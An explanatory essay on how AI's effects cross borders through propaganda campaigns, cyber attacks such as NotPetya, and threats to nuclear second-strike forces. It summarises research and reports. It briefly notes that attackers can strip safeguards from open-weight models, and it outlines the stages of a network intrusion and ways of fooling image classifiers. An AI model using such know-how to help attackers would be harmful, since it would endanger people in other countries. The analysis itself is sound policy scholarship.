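# How AI affects other countries through propaganda, cyber attacks and nuclear deterrence

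## Basic concepts of propaganda, cyber operations and nuclear deterrence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work people would otherwise do using perception, language or judgement. It usually affects whoever adopts it and their staff or customers, but some effects reach other countries. Here, a spillover is an effect on people or states that took no part in the decision to use a system. Spillovers can affect people whose social media a neighbouring government fills with machine-written posts, or patients of a hospital whose computers a foreign gang has locked.

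Some spillovers are single events, such as a power cut. Others are erosive effects, in which damage builds up gradually, as when people lose trust in video evidence or a government loses confidence that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. Both kinds occur in propaganda, cyber operations and nuclear deterrence, three fields whose specialists use largely separate vocabularies.

### Propaganda and influence operations

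The phrase "computational propaganda" dates from the 2010s. It comes from an Oxford Internet Institute project that the European Research Council funded with nearly €2 million between 2015 and 2020. Philip Howard led the project, and he and the media scholar Samuel Woolley wrote the definitions that others now use.

*Political Communication, Computational Propaganda, and Autonomous Agents* (Woolley and Howard, 2016) described computational propaganda as a combination of social media platforms, autonomous software and big data used to influence public opinion. This definition did not require the content to be false. *Computational Propaganda Worldwide* (Woolley and Howard, 2017) instead defined the term as the deliberate spreading of misleading information over social media by algorithms, automation and "human curation", meaning people choosing and steering what the software spreads. In short,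 computational propaganda is the use of algorithms and automation to spread misleading political content online.

Political bots in that period were crude programs that ran social media accounts, performed simple, repetitive tasks and passed as people. With enough of them, one operator could fake a crowd. The Oxford team looked for bots in nine countries, interviewing 65 experts and analysing tens of millions of posts. Highly automated accounts produced about 45 percent of the Twitter activity the team studied in Russia. Opinion manipulation on the Chinese platform Weibo was not automated, and mainland Chinese propaganda aimed at Taiwan was heavily coordinated but only partly automated. Woolley and Howard concluded that the most powerful campaigns combined bots with human trolls. The team measured activity but could learn little about how many people changed their minds, partly because the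 platforms disclosed so little.

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to change opinion or behaviour in a target population. It need not involve computers and can be carried out by, for example, bribing a newspaper editor. Writers disagree about whether secrecy is essential. *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* uses the term broadly, for organised attempts to affect an audience, including the American government's effort to build public support for the Iraq war. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, uses "covert influence operation" for deceptive attempts to influence an audience by people who hide their identity or aims.

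OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how ChatGPT users who were very likely in Russia generated posts to promote an "International Burke Institute", which claimed an address in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favorably. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. The social media posts typically got few views.

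Governments also try to persuade foreigners openly, and this is widely accepted. Public Safety Canada's *Understanding foreign interference* treats lobbying, diplomacy and public statements as a normal part of international affairs, and reserves the word "interference" for activity that is covert, deceptive or coercive. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Defining foreign interference* makes much the same distinction. On this view, an ambassador who publishes an article under her own name is exercising influence, but she is interfering if she publishes it under the name of an invented local professor, even if every sentence in it is true. Whether an activity is legal is a poor guide to whether it is interference. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), describes foreign information manipulation as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour.

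Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a state is covertly running a channel. The EEAS examined about 3,000 of the channels that appeared most often in the incidents it recorded in 2025. It classed 9.5 percent as official or state-controlled outlets and the other 90.5 percent as covert. But most of the covert channels, 86 percent of the whole sample, are "state-aligned" channels whose operators the EEAS has not identified, so the covert figure depends partly on analysts' judgement of how the channels behave.

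The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. For example, once people know that convincing fakes are common, a politician caught on tape can say that the tape is fake. Nobody has to forge anything for this to work, as long as the public has heard about forgeries.

### Cyber operations

A cyber operation is an attempt to get into or interfere with someone else's computers, and it happens in stages. In an attack on an electricity company, for example, the attackers first look for a target by finding out which programs the company runs, which of its machines are reachable from the internet, and which employees open email from strangers. Then they enter, perhaps by tricking someone out of a password or exploiting a flaw in a program. The first machine they reach is rarely the one they want, so they move through the network, collecting passwords and permissions,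 until they get to the customer records or the controls of the grid. In the last stage, they take or damage data.

Security specialists call this sequence a kill chain, and the EEAS also applies the term to propaganda campaigns. Splitting an attack into stages lets defenders look for a countermeasure at each one, and stopping the attackers at any single stage may be enough.

Espionage, crime and sabotage differ in the intruder's purpose. Spies copy information and hope nobody notices. Criminals want money, which they often get with ransomware, software that scrambles the victim's files until the victim pays. Saboteurs want something to stop working. All three may behave alike until the last stage, and a saboteur could use the same route into a power grid's controls as a spy.

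A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix it. Zero-days are among the most valuable ways to break into a system because even careful customers have no fix to install, whereas attacks through ordinary flaws depend on customers who have not installed the available fix. Each use of a zero-day risks ending this advantage, because it gives defenders a chance to find the flaw and fix it.

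Attribution is the identification of who carried out an attack or campaign, and it usually starts from small slips. The Burke Institute's website called a former German government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, after its parties' colours, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages, so OpenAI inferred that somebody had machine-translated a Slavic text. That clue points to a language but does not identify a government. OpenAI also could not establish how the operators in Russia were connected with a handful of people in Israel who may also have represented the institute. Of the 540 incidents of information manipulation that the EEAS recorded in 2025, it attributed 29 percent to Russia and 6 percent to China. It left the other 65 percent unattributed, though it saw signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks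 in those too. Attackers can also plant false clues, in both propaganda and cyber operations.

Identifying who launched an attack does not show how much AI contributed to it. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. A successful attack involving AI is not in itself evidence of uplift, because the same people might have managed it with older tools.

### Nuclear deterrence

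Deterring an attack means persuading the other side that it would lose more than it would gain. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on the threat of retaliation. For example, two hostile states, A and B, might each have 100 nuclear missiles on trucks that drive around large forests, with each missile able to destroy a city. A's leaders might want to disarm B, but if they attack and a few of B's trucks survive, B can destroy a few of A's cities in return. The risk of such retaliation deters both states from attacking.

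This calculation works only while B has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate even after the worst nuclear attack A can launch. Hiding weapons is one of the main ways to get this capability, and real states hide them on submarines as well as trucks. A counterforce attack tries to take the capability away by targeting the opponent's nuclear weapons and their command rather than its cities.

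Counterforce has to be almost perfect to be of any use. Suppose A has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each of B's 100 trucks, independently of the others. On average ten trucks survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. At 99 percent per truck, one survives on average and the chance of destroying them all rises to about 37 percent. These chances of destroying every truck depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If A breaks the code the trucks use to report their positions, it may find all of them together, but if B then changes the code, A may find none.

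Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. A and B have it as long as each trusts its forests to hide its trucks. If B's generals come to suspect that A can see through the trees, they have reason to build more trucks, to fire at the first sign of an attack, or, in a bad enough crisis, to strike first while they still have weapons to fire. Their suspicion gives them these reasons even if A's sensors are useless.

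Missile defences can also upset the balance. If ten of B's missiles would survive a first strike and A builds a shield that can stop ten, B can no longer retaliate effectively. A's public sees the shield as protection, but to B it looks like part of a plan to attack. China and Russia object in similar terms to the Golden Dome, a missile shield that President Trump plans for the United States. Dawn's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US on nuclear, security issues* reported that in May 2026 the two governments called it a threat to global strategic stability.

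Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people and systems that detect an attack, decide on a response and transmit orders. B's NC3 would include the radars that watch for incoming missiles, the president and a few advisers, and the radio links to the missile trucks. Command counts as a counterforce target because missiles are no use without orders, so A could try to cut those links instead of attacking the trucks. Computers have long been part of such systems, which creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. An officer with ten minutes to judge a warning on a screen would have little time to check it.

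### The end of New START

For decades, treaties kept the two largest nuclear arsenals within known limits. The last of these treaties, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers each. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, the reasoning was that each country could meet its security needs under these caps because that many weapons were enough to hold the other at risk.

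The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that there had been no such gap since 1972. In *Statement by the Secretary-General*, UN secretary-general António Guterres (2026) called the expiry a grave moment for international peace. In September 2025, President Putin had proposed that both countries keep to the limits for another year. According to NTI, a group that works on nuclear risks, Trump first said that this sounded "like a good idea", but by January he was content to let the treaty lapse and make a better one later. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend the treaty mainly to the war in Ukraine and American worries about China.

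China has never accepted a limit on its strategic nuclear weapons. US Department of Defense estimates cited by NTI put its stockpile in the low 600s, nearly triple its size in 2020, and on course to reach 1,000 warheads by 2030. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official interviewed by the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the New START limits were outdated, partly for this reason. China's buildup adds a state C to the example of the two forests, and A's leaders may think an arsenal that seemed ample against B is too small against B and C together.

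On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) called the promise useful but badly insufficient, noting that these three countries, with France and Britain, have had a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 that has produced no tangible arms control.

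### Five things AI systems do

AI performs many of the same functions in propaganda, hacking and nuclear strategy as it does in everyday life. Classification sorts items into categories, as when an email filter separates spam from other messages. Recognition identifies a particular thing in an image, sound or other signal, as when a phone unlocks for its owner's face. Prediction estimates something unknown from past data, such as the chance of rain tomorrow. Optimisation searches for the best choice by a stated measure, such as the fastest route for a delivery van to reach all its customers. Autonomous operation means carrying out a series of actions without a person approving each one. A robotic lawnmower that cuts the grass and returns to its charger is a simple example.

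These functions overlap. Recognising a face also involves classifying it as the owner's or somebody else's, and most products combine several functions.

Generative models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, work by prediction. A language model predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a text. The program adds this to the text and runs the model again, and by repeating these steps it can produce whole articles. Image generators likewise build up a picture from predicted elements. In the Burke Institute campaign, people typed requests into a language model, and the posts it wrote went up on social media.

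An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a sequence of actions with little human direction. Most current agents are built around a language model. The model can output a command, such as a web search or a piece of code to run. A surrounding program executes the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then predicts what should come next. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. By late 2026, capable agents are in general use. Anyone with a subscription can give one a goal in a sentence or two and leave it to work. Propagandists and hackers can do the same, to the extent that the provider's safeguards allow.

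## How five uses of AI cause effects across borders

Classification, recognition, prediction, optimisation and autonomous operation can all affect other countries, but each also has many uses that affect nobody abroad. Whether a particular use has effects abroad depends less on which of the five functions it involves than on what connects the system to other countries.

### A test for spillovers

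Three criteria help identify the uses that matter: whether the effects can cross a border, whether they harm people who had no part in the decision, and whether the damage accumulates. A use that meets the first two causes a spillover. If the damage also accumulates, the effect is erosive.

A farmer might fly a drone over her maize and use a classifier to tell crop from weeds in its pictures. If the classifier makes mistakes, she sprays the wrong plants and loses part of her harvest. The harm stays in her country, and she chose the system herself. But if the manufacturer sells the classifier to farms in forty countries, lets it steer their sprayers and updates it over the internet, anyone who breaks into the update server can ruin harvests in all forty. People who have never heard of the classifier would then pay more for food, so this use passes the test even though the classifier's function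 is the same.

An AI system can operate across a border without its effects falling on another country. For example, a Norwegian bank might constantly send data abroad to a rented fraud detector that runs on American servers. If the detector misses a fraud, the bank that chose it still bears the loss.

Accumulation is the hardest part to judge because each contribution may be too small to notice. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses "risk factor" for a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to it, without being a catastrophe itself. The paper is about catastrophes that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, but the idea also applies on a smaller scale. If people stop trusting video, that is not a disaster in itself, but their government will find it harder to prove in a crisis that a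 reported attack never happened.

All the propaganda, cyber and nuclear uses of AI in this table can harm people in other countries. The words in brackets show how the harm would usually occur.

| Function | Propaganda | Cyber operations | Nuclear deterrence | A use that fails the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Sorting foreign voters by opinion to send each group different messages (erosive) | Sorting possible ransomware victims by how much they could pay (single events) | Sorting radar signals into missiles and false alarms, where a mistake could lead to a strike (single event) | Sorting crop from weeds on one farm |
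| Recognition | Spotting posts on a chosen topic so that bots can reply (erosive) | Spotting machines abroad that run a flawed program (single events) | Spotting missile trucks in satellite images, so that their owner doubts its deterrent (erosive) | Unlocking a phone |
| Prediction | Writing posts that pass as a local person's (erosive) | Estimating where in a program flaws are likely (single events) | Forecasting an enemy attack, where a wrong forecast could start a war (single event) | Forecasting one shop's sales |
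| Optimisation | Testing versions of a story to find the one foreigners share most (erosive) | Finding the quickest way through a power company's network (single event) | Matching weapons to targets in a plan to disarm a rival, which then builds more weapons (erosive) | Planning a van's deliveries |
| Autonomous operation | Running thousands of fake accounts (erosive) | Breaking into networks in many countries at once (single events) | Following submarines with undersea drones (erosive) | Mowing a lawn |

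The propaganda uses all do their damage gradually, while most of the cyber uses do theirs at once. Nuclear uses can do either. A false alarm could start a war within minutes, whereas better reconnaissance wears down a rival's confidence over years.

### Shared networks, shared software and the spread of tools

AI's effects cross borders most directly through shared networks. Over the internet, someone can send a message or a malicious program at almost no cost to a country whose police cannot arrest the sender. This was possible long before AI, but it took a lot of labour because somebody had to study the victims and write to them in their own language.

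*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) uses the example of spear phishing, which means tricking a particular person with a tailored message that often appears to come from a friend or colleague. Ordinary phishing sends everyone the same message and rarely works. Spear phishing works better but takes skilled labour, so attackers had to choose between reach and effectiveness. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to ease this trade-off, perhaps so much that attackers would not need to speak their victims' language.

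Shared software is a separate route across borders, because even countries that block foreign websites run many of the same programs as other countries. An attacker who finds a flaw in a common operating system can exploit it in every country that uses that system. AI may speed up the search for such flaws, and AI systems are themselves shared software. Brundage and colleagues warned that a single attack could make a large number of robots fail together, because robots that run identical AI systems will all make the same mistake when they receive the same misleading input.

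Effects also spread when tools reach weaker actors. A well-funded organisation develops a tool, then publishes it, sells it or has it stolen. Others copy it for almost nothing, and eventually a group that could never have developed it is using it. In 2018 researchers were already reproducing many new AI algorithms within days or weeks of publication. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts. It loses that control with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that attackers who control such a model can break its safeguards.

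### NotPetya

A cyber attack in 2017 combined these three routes without using AI. On 27 June, malicious software now known as NotPetya began scrambling data on computers in Ukraine. In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military and called the attack part of a Kremlin effort to destabilise Ukraine. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian businesses had suffered too.

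*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes how NotPetya spread. The attackers planted a back door in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian companies used to report their taxes. This gave them a way into most companies operating in the country, including subsidiaries of multinationals. The software then moved from the subsidiaries through internal networks to offices abroad.

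NotPetya spread without human help, using a tool called EternalBlue. The US National Security Agency had developed the tool, and a hacking group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked it two months before the attack. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many firms had not installed it. One machine without the fix could be enough for NotPetya to spread, because it collected passwords from that machine's memory and used them to enter machines that did have the fix. It displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had no way to track the codes that would unscramble the files, so victims gained nothing by paying.

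The drug maker Merck lost about $670 million, FedEx $400 million and the shipping company Maersk $300 million. Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. The eight listed companies that Crosignani and colleagues studied, all based outside Ukraine and Russia, together lost about $1.8 billion. Their customers lost another $7.3 billion by a conservative estimate, and customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. Some of the damage lasted, because customers became more likely to drop the affected suppliers.

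According to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), the security firm ESET estimated that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. That figure cannot include the customers' losses, because the $9 billion lost by these companies and their customers would then be a fifth of the total, and Ukraine would have lost about $36 billion, roughly a third of its annual economic output.

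People far from the war also lost medical services. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) describes a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals that went without its computer systems for cardiology, radiology and surgery for about a week. The GRU is Russia's military intelligence agency. The charges against the officers have not been proven in court.

AI could make an attack like NotPetya larger, but also more precise. That attack damaged whatever it reached. An AI agent might check who owned each machine before damaging it, so an attacker who wanted to hurt only Ukraine would cause less harm elsewhere.

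### The 2018 reports

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 26-author report that grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford, came out eight months after NotPetya. Brundage and colleagues predicted that AI would expand existing threats by making attacks cheaper, and would create new threats, such as convincing imitations of a person's voice. They also predicted that the typical attack would become more effective, better targeted and harder to attribute. They did not settle whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run. But they expected that people would be harder to protect from manipulation than computers from hacking, and thought constant low- and medium-level attacks could erode trust within societies and between governments.

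In July 2018 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, which covered many of the same dangers but organised them by what governments and their opponents might do with AI. In propaganda, for example, software could use patterns in people's online behaviour to predict which messages they would favour, then tailor messages to them. In cyber operations, machine learning could give small groups and even individuals abilities that previously required the resources of a state or a large corporation.

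The CNAS report also used Watergate, in a section on "the end of truth", to explain what convincing forgeries could do. President Nixon kept enough support in the Senate to stay in office through two years of investigative reporting, and lost it only when the public could hear him on tape approving a cover-up. If forging such a tape had been easy, Nixon could have claimed the liar's dividend by dismissing the real one as fake.

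Both reports were forecasts based on early prototypes and expert judgement. The prediction that AI would expand existing threats has held up best in cyber operations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI had so far mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger. Its effect on the number of attacks was unknown, since better detection could also increase the number recorded.

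Brundage and colleagues left out dangers that arise between actors who mean no harm, such as a race in which competitors neglect safety. They called these dangers real and urgent but outside the scope of their report. CNAS touched on such dangers, suggesting that job losses from automation could increase nationalism and so make conflict between states more likely.

### Rivals' reactions and the security dilemma

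One country's AI can affect another even if no message, program or weapon crosses the border, because rivals react to what they think the AI can do. This is an example of the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe. If state A builds a missile shield, state B may add missiles in case A plans to attack, and A may then enlarge the shield. Both end up poorer and in more danger, although neither wanted a war.

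Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that dividing AI's dangers into misuse and accidents leaves some out. Even if a technology works as designed and nobody misuses it, it can do harm by changing the situation in which people make decisions. They called this structural risk and gave the example of Europe's railways before the First World War. On one interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered.

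In the nuclear version of this argument, B escalates early in a crisis because it fears that A's AI can find B's missiles and submarines. AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war, even if the fighting involved no AI.

Hacking produces what scholars call the cybersecurity dilemma. States have reasons to break into each other's networks before a crisis starts, if only to learn what the other side is planning. But a government that finds an intruder in its power grid may be unable to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing sabotage. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, each state has more reason to get into the other's networks first. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) adds that AI could make attackers harder to identify, which would make attacking less risky. Armed forces that depend on AI would also give their enemies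 new targets, such as data centres.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma gets worse when attack is easier than defence. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds a more complicated relationship in a model where two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large arsenals to keep the peace and fight large wars when it fails. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be smaller and quicker. This last result is hard to apply to nuclear rivals, because even a quick war between them would be large.

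### Whether better tools help attackers or defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance between attackers and defenders can shift even when both sides invest equally. The effects of giving both sides the same better tools may therefore not cancel out.

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that when both sides of a conflict invest more, the attacker can benefit at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. Armies are an example. When two armies are small, the defender cannot guard the whole border, and the attacker can concentrate its troops at a gap. If both armies double, the main effect is that more attacking troops get through. If they keep growing, the defender eventually has enough soldiers to guard the entire border, and attacks begin to fail because defending a position is easier than storming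 it. In 1940 the German army exploited a gap in France's fortifications, the Maginot Line, which did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. France might therefore have fared better if both countries had spent twice as much.

The same pattern appears in a simple model of the search for zero-days. Suppose a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds D and fixes them. If the two sides search independently, the chance that the defender has missed any given flaw is (N − D)/N. The attacker can therefore expect to end up with this many zero-days:

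A × (N − D) / N

If a program has ten flaws and an attacker and a defender each find one at random, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 zero-days (flaws the defender hasn't found). That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five flaws, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten. So when both sides get better search tools, the attacker benefits until each side is finding half the flaws, and the defender benefits after that.

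Real software differs from this model. Attackers and defenders who use similar AI tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favour defenders. But programmers keep adding new flaws, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that AI coding assistants can add them too. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defenders would have a decisive advantage only if they could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared. Their shorter article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks defenders will eventually be able to find and fix every flaw in a given program. Even if he is right, attackers may benefit from AI before defenders do.

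The model also assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, but NotPetya exploited machines whose owners had not installed an available fix. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats finding and fixing as separate bottlenecks. In its model, flaws wait in a queue for repair, and the number of attackers targeting each flaw can grow while it waits. If AI speeds up only the repairs, attackers can still get ahead through flaws that defenders have not found. AI's abilities to find and fix flaws do differ in practice. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI found 77 percent and fixed 61 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code.

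Some contests may never reach the stage that favours defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its target. On average, two out of ten missiles get through, and 20 out of 100. The ship cannot solve this by firing many more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. If a national missile shield worked like this, building more missiles and interceptors would favour the state with the missiles. That could stabilise nuclear deterrence, since the state might be keeping those missiles for retaliation.

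Nobody knows how far the search for software flaws has moved along this path. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* cites recent work suggesting that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* gives reasons on both sides. An attacker may need only one serious flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them, but the defender has a chance to notice the attacker at each stage of the attack.

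### How quickly organisations can use AI

These arguments concern what AI makes possible, but armed forces may take a long time to use it. Perry World House argues that AI's military consequences depend more on organisations than on the abilities of any one model. Militaries usually gain an advantage by working a new capability into their training, doctrine and routines, which is slow. A navy with excellent software for finding submarines, for example, still needs sensors in the right waters, crews who can use the results and commanders who trust them. On this view, a better model changes little at first, and governments have years rather than months to agree on limits.

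This is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden changes in the nuclear balance, but it applies less well to propaganda and crime. A ransomware gang has no doctrine to revise and no procurement office, so if a new model can find software flaws or write convincing Ukrainian, the gang can start using it the day it becomes available. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that AI agents can be effective attackers without being expert hackers. But access to a tool does not guarantee results. The people behind the Burke Institute had ChatGPT, and hardly anyone saw their posts.

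Organisations that are slow to adopt AI can even make spillovers worse when they are under attack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, defenders in critical sectors find AI tools difficult to adopt because there are no standard ways to check their quality, a problem attackers don't face. A hospital cannot risk using a security agent that might shut down its radiology system by mistake, but a gang attacking the hospital loses little if its own agent fails.

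A rival may also respond to a new technology before an organisation has absorbed it. Missiles and submarines take many years to build, so B's planners have to consider what A's navy might be able to do with AI in the 2040s. They may order more weapons now, even if A's navy never learns to use the software well.

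## Models of whether AI can find hidden nuclear forces

States protect their second-strike capability by hardening their weapons (putting missiles in reinforced silos), hiding them, and building too many to destroy. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that technology is undermining both hardening and hiding, and that cuts in arsenals since the Cold War had made numbers a weaker protection.

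*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that hardening protects silos less than it used to because warheads have become more accurate. It estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance today. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, an attacker would have needed 49 of the old warheads to be 99 percent sure of destroying one silo, but needs only two of the new ones. The gain in accuracy came from better navigation and guidance, so it would matter even without AI.

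AI matters more for finding weapons that move. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The Belfer Center brief says that radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and the speed at which computers process their data have improved since then, but it still calls finding mobile forces a major challenge. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) also describes a growing ability to attack other states' mobile nuclear forces.

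### Searching for a moving launcher

Suppose one of A's satellites photographs one of B's missile trucks, which then drives off at 40 km/h in an unknown direction. After t hours, the truck can be anywhere within 40t kilometres of where it was photographed, so A has to search a circle of π(40t)² square kilometres.

| Time since the last sighting | Farthest the truck can be | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
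| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² |
| 24 minutes | 16 km | 800 km² |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² |
| 3 hours | 120 km | 45,200 km² |

The search area grows with the square of the time since the last sighting, so waiting six times as long makes it 36 times larger. After three hours it is bigger than Switzerland. Real search areas are smaller because the truck has to stay on roads or firm ground, but shorter gaps between sightings still help A a lot.

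Lieber and Press assumed that satellites would pass over the roads every 24 minutes, with drones and other aircraft watching from a distance. If an analyst then needs ten minutes to spot the truck in a picture and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, up to 64 minutes pass between the sighting and the explosion, and the truck can be anywhere in an area of 5,700 km². If AI does the analyst's work instantly, the area falls to 4,100 km². This helps, but A still needs many more satellites, or weapons much closer to B.

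*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn 2018) describes a model of this problem from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. If missiles took ten minutes to arrive, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads to cover everywhere a single launcher might have gone. With cruise missiles fired from close by, the attacker would need only one or two warheads. If the flight time were only a few minutes, even conventional weapons might work, and a threat to use them is easier to believe than a nuclear threat.

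But B would probably notice such weapons gathering near its borders and might fire first for fear of losing its missiles. Geist and Lohn suggest that states could agree to keep these weapons a certain distance away, which is easier to verify than a limit on software.

A also has to decide which weapon to send after which truck, and the best assignment changes whenever the trucks move. In the late 1980s, an American project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to automate this work with expert systems, which are programs that follow rules written by specialists. It was meant to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bomber crews to attack Soviet mobile missiles. Today's software could plan much faster, but it cannot make up for an old or mistaken sighting.

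### Recognising launchers and fooling the software

A classifier can search far more satellite pictures than people can, but when targets are rare, most of what it flags can be false alarms. Suppose B has 100 missile trucks and 100,000 other large trucks. If A's classifier recognises 99 percent of the missile trucks and mistakes 1 percent of the others for missile trucks, it will flag 99 real targets and 1,000 false ones.

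A can check these with another type of sensor. If this sensor has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the classifier's, about 98 real targets and ten false ones remain. Combining data this way is called sensor fusion. It removes nearly all the false targets here, but A has now missed two real launchers, either of which could destroy a city.

Better sensors have made some hiding places useless. Synthetic aperture radar, or SAR, makes images from radio echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. 38 North's *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine* (2020) reports that a commercial radar satellite revealed a North Korean submarine under an awning that hid it from optical satellites. But the submarine was in its usual dock at a known shipyard, which is much easier to search than a forest or an ocean.

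B's possible responses include hiding launchers in tunnels and under bridges or netting, building decoys, and attacking A's satellites. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed several such responses in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. A decoy with the right shape, heat and radar echo also undermines sensor fusion, because it fools all the sensors at once and their mistakes are no longer independent.

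B can also try to fool the classifier itself. Researchers have altered pictures so slightly that people don't notice, but software puts them in any category the researchers choose. At a RAND workshop in 2017, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generating realistic fake data, disagreed because states could use such techniques to hide their launchers.

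Fooling a classifier is harder with real trucks than with computer files. B cannot edit A's pictures, so it would have to paint or cover its trucks in patterns that work from above and in any weather. It would also have little chance to test them on A's classifier. But A also cannot know which of B's tricks will work until it attacks. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* expects AI to be most useful in war for finding and fooling, because it is excellent at picking out hidden objects but easy to deceive. A 2019 article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, went further, suggesting that deception could be AI's most important military use.

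### Submarines

Submarines are harder to find than trucks because seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Navies mainly listen for them, but only low-frequency sound travels far, and the sea distorts it. Submarines are also getting quieter, and shipping is making the oceans noisier. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide.

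AI could help by classifying sounds, for example by distinguishing a submarine's faint hum from the sounds of whales and cargo ships. Sensor fusion could combine the sound with the small disturbance that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, or with traces of a wake on the surface.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, doubted that this would be enough. They noted that a navy has to detect an object, classify it as a missile submarine, track it and then attack it. If each step has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of destroying one submarine is 0.95^4, or 81 percent, and the chance of destroying five at once is 36 percent. A single surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

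Horowitz and colleagues think cheap underwater drones do not solve the problem. Small drones have short-range sensors and limited batteries, so a navy would need enormous numbers of them. The drones also have to report what they find, but underwater links are slow and short-range, and B can jam relays on the surface. Even after a drone finds a submarine, the nearest ship or aircraft able to attack it may be so far away that the submarine escapes.

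Navies would need fewer sensors to watch narrow passages. But Horowitz and colleagues found that only British and Chinese missile submarines have to go through such passages to reach their main targets, and China can also reach its main targets with land-based missiles.

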